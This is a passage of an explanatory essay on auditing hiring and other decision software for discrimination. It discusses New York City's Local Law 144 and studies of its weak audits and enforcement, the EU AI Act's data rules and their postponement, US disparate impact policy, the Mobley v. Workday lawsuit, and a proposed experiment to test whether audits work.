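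Five companies are very few to draw a conclusion from. If the researchers had chosen the three companies at random and naming them had no effect, all three would still have done better than the other two one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose three companies out of five. The large improvements at the named companies make chance a less likely explanation, but those companies may also have had more money or better researchers.

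Facebook's response to bad publicity was narrower. As Katyal recounts, journalists revealed in 2016 that the company sorted users by "ethnic affinity" and let advertisers exclude some of these groups. Facebook first defended the categories, but three months later it removed them from advertisements for housing, credit and jobs. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, filed a complaint that another Facebook tool still let employers advertise jobs only to men.

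Publicity can also lead to a change that doesn't last. British police chiefs, for example, decided to raise the threshold of their face-search software but soon reversed the decision. Auditors therefore have to return after the first improvement and check for faults they didn't measure before.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires a yearly independent audit of software that employers use to screen applicants or choose people for promotion. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. The audit has to report impact ratios by sex and race, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply however low its ratios are.

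Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them, about 5%, and notices from 13.

Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law applies to them, so the other 95% did not necessarily break it. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a person's judgement. An employer that treats the score as one factor among several may not need an audit, even if the score strongly influences its staff.

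For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year looking for every published audit. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. The reports covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to manage job applications.

Slightly more than half of the audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios concerned race or combinations of race and sex. Publishing the figures has therefore exposed some possible discrimination, but the audits are unreliable for several reasons.

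Missing group labels are the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If *s* of the *n* known members of a group were selected and *x* applicants have no label, the group's true selection rate must lie between

*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*),

on the extreme assumption that all the unlabelled applicants belong to that group. Suppose the tool selected 27 of 100 known Black applicants and 30% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.9. If another 50 applicants have no label, the true ratio for Black applicants could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.7.

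Where the audits gave enough information for this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this figure rests on an extreme and unrealistic assumption about the unlabelled applicants. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the labelled ones, the share fell to 28%, which is still a lot of uncertainty for a published audit.

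Auditors can leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often excluded Native American and Native Hawaiian applicants from the results. The law also doesn't require results for age or disability.

Some audits contained almost no evidence about real hiring. The law allows an auditor to use test data when there are too few real applications. One audit used scores from a random number generator, which tend to be similar for every group whatever the software does. Auditors can also combine data from several employers, so an employer may publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

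For software that gives each applicant a score, the law's impact ratio compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This may have little to do with who gets an interview. If 500 men and 500 women apply and 250 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 50 applicants and 40 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.25.

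The city did little to correct these problems. New York State's comptroller, who reviews public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that city officials had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's 311 line to complain about hiring software, and 75% never reached the right agency. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm performs such audits, also describes poor handling of complaints and inadequate reviews.

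The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It now has more money and staff and a commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). It will have to divide its attention between hiring software and other priorities, such as personalised prices, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day could become large for an employer that ignored the law for a year, but only if the agency pursued the case.

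It is hard to tell whether the law has made any tool fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 and could compare 13 of them with reports from 2024. Some of the later reports used data from the same period as the earlier ones, and many gave no version number for the software. If a ratio rose from 0.7 to 0.85, a reader couldn't tell whether the vendor had improved the model or the auditor had used data from different applicants.

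### Who can delay a launch

Studies of product teams help explain why an audit may come too late. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) interviewed people at ten large companies and surveyed 267 practitioners for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*. Teams often struggled to work out in advance which groups and kinds of unfairness to check for, and wanted help auditing their products more proactively. This suggests that many found problems only after release.

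Most of the interviewees said their teams saw data collection as the most important place to intervene, whereas researchers had mainly produced methods for correcting a model trained on fixed data. The researchers' tools often seemed to reflect the available methods more than practitioners' needs, so fairness tools can also be a product of method-first development.

The interviews may make the industry look better than it is. Many people declined to take part because they feared bad publicity or revealing trade secrets, so teams with the most to hide may be missing. The study is also from 2019, and some companies have since created specialist groups to review their products.

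Companies that hire ethics specialists don't necessarily give them the power to change products. In 2023 Sanna Ali and colleagues published interviews with technology workers whose job was to introduce AI ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and took personal risks when they raised problems. In an earlier study with 48 practitioners, Michael Madaio and colleagues found that a fairness checklist could support employees who were already trying to raise such problems. A checklist gives an employee a formal reason to ask for a test, but a manager can still decide that the launch matters more.

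A company could give its auditors the right to delay a launch until managers answer their findings in writing. Managers would find this kind of audit much harder to ignore than one that only produces a report. The rule would also make it possible to count how often auditors delayed products and to see what changed as a result.

### The law in December 2026

The EU's rules come closest to regulating how a team chooses its data. The EU AI Act's *Article 10* applies to high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring, credit and public benefits. Developers will have to

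- document where their data came from and, for personal data, why somebody originally collected them;
- state what they assume the data measure;
- assess whether the data are available, sufficient and suitable;
- look for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent them;
- identify gaps in the data that would stop them from complying, and how to fill those gaps.

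Article 10 also requires the data to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. These duties would make a data-first team explain why its found data suit the task. Under them, the maker of the health-care product would have had to write down that it was using medical costs to measure need. But Article 10 doesn't forbid found data, and a developer could comply without asking affected people whether they want the system.

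Companies don't have to follow these rules yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. According to European Parliament Research's guide *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), rules for high-risk uses such as hiring will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The EU postponed the rules partly because the European standards bodies missed their deadlines for the technical standards that would help companies comply. By October 2026 they had published only one.

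Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required developers and users of AI in important decisions to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In 2025, legislators moved its start from February to 30 June 2026 and planned to revise it again. Even on that schedule, the duties would have been in force for only five months by December 2026, so little can be known yet about their effect on products.

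US federal policy has moved away from disparate impact claims, the kind that an impact ratio supports. Under Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work, a practice that puts one group at a disadvantage without a good business reason can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes the argument, in a June 2026 federal memo, that enforcing disparate impact contradicts Title VII. But Congress wrote the rule into Title VII in 1991, and neither an order nor a memo can repeal it, so individuals can still sue.

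Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination in 2023. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said employers using Workday's software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday denies that its software discriminates. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that the company could be sued as an agent of the employers, and in 2025 let other applicants aged 40 and over join his age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. In October 2026, Mills still described the case as a test of whether AI suppliers can face discrimination claims, in this instance under state law.

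The case matters for product development because Mobley sued Workday, the company that builds the model. Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, who usually can't change the model they bought. If Workday were liable, it would have a financial reason to improve the model. A lawsuit can also give plaintiffs access to internal records that external auditors rarely see.

Mills mentions another case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, which tests whether scores for job applicants count as consumer reports, as credit reports do. US law gives people the right to see such reports and dispute errors. If the claim succeeds, applicants may be able to challenge a wrong score without first proving that the software is worse for their group.

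### The case against such duties

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act places excessive demands on high-risk systems and that postponing them only delays the problem. The EU accepts in the amending regulation that the burden has been heavier than expected, but it blames delays in publishing standards and in national authorities' preparations. Publishing the standards would help companies that don't know how to comply, but it wouldn't answer Raposo's objection to the duties themselves.

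A fixed audit cost is hardest on small companies. If an audit costs $50,000, a supplier that screens a million applicants pays 5 cents for each, while an employer that screens 1,000 with its own tool pays $50. Auditing a supplier once would be cheaper than auditing each of its customers, but results combined across employers could hide discrimination at one of them. A reasonable compromise might be a full audit of the supplier's product and a short check of how each large employer uses it.

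Another objection is that legal duties push companies towards quotas. President Trump made this argument about disparate impact in his 2025 order. Suppose an employer selects 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women. The easiest way to reach an impact ratio of 0.8 is to select 40 more women, whatever their qualifications. An employer that fears a lawsuit may do this quietly instead of paying experts to defend its selection process, and some men would then lose out on jobs because of their sex.

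Defenders reply that the law doesn't require equal selection rates. An employer can keep a requirement that disadvantages women if it is necessary for the job, unless there is an equally effective alternative that discriminates less. Since 1991, Title VII has also banned employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex. The employer in the example should look for a requirement that excludes women but doesn't predict job performance, such as having no career breaks. Dropping it could raise the ratio without lowering standards.

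This reply is right about the law, but it doesn't show how nervous employers behave. More than half of the published New York audits contain a ratio below 0.8, which is weak evidence that employers there aren't using quotas to reach it. But the city sets no minimum ratio and has rarely checked, so employers may have felt little pressure to raise their ratios. A law with heavy penalties for a low ratio would be more likely to lead to the quotas that critics fear.

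### How to find out whether audits work

An experiment could separate the effect of publicity from that of information:

1. Researchers test 40 products of the same type and measure the error rates for several groups.
2. They send every company its results in private, then choose 20 companies at random and publish their names and results.
3. A year later they test all the products on new people, including groups and tasks that the first test left out.
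4. They record which products the companies withdrew, and whether any company changed what its model predicts.

If publicly named companies improved more than those that received their results privately, publicity would explain the difference. If both groups improved equally, private results might be enough, but researchers would also need a group that received no results to check whether companies would have improved anyway. If companies improved only on the original test, they would have fixed little beyond what the auditors measured.

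Even with 40 products, the experiment could detect only a large effect. If 30% of the unnamed companies halved their gaps, a little over 70% of the named ones would have to do the same for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some researchers would also object to keeping quiet about 20 products that might be harming people. Publishing all the results after the second test could reduce this problem.

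The EU's new dates also give researchers a chance to study legal duties. Researchers could measure gaps between groups in the results of hiring software before and after the rules take effect in December 2027, and compare products sold in the EU with those sold only elsewhere. They would have to start before then, because a company's later records may not show how its product used to perform.

New York could learn more from its existing law at little cost. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to a public collection, keep old audits available and state which version of the software was audited. Researchers could then follow a product from year to year. If the city also required auditors to use recent data from real applicants, a rising impact ratio would be much better evidence that the product had changed.
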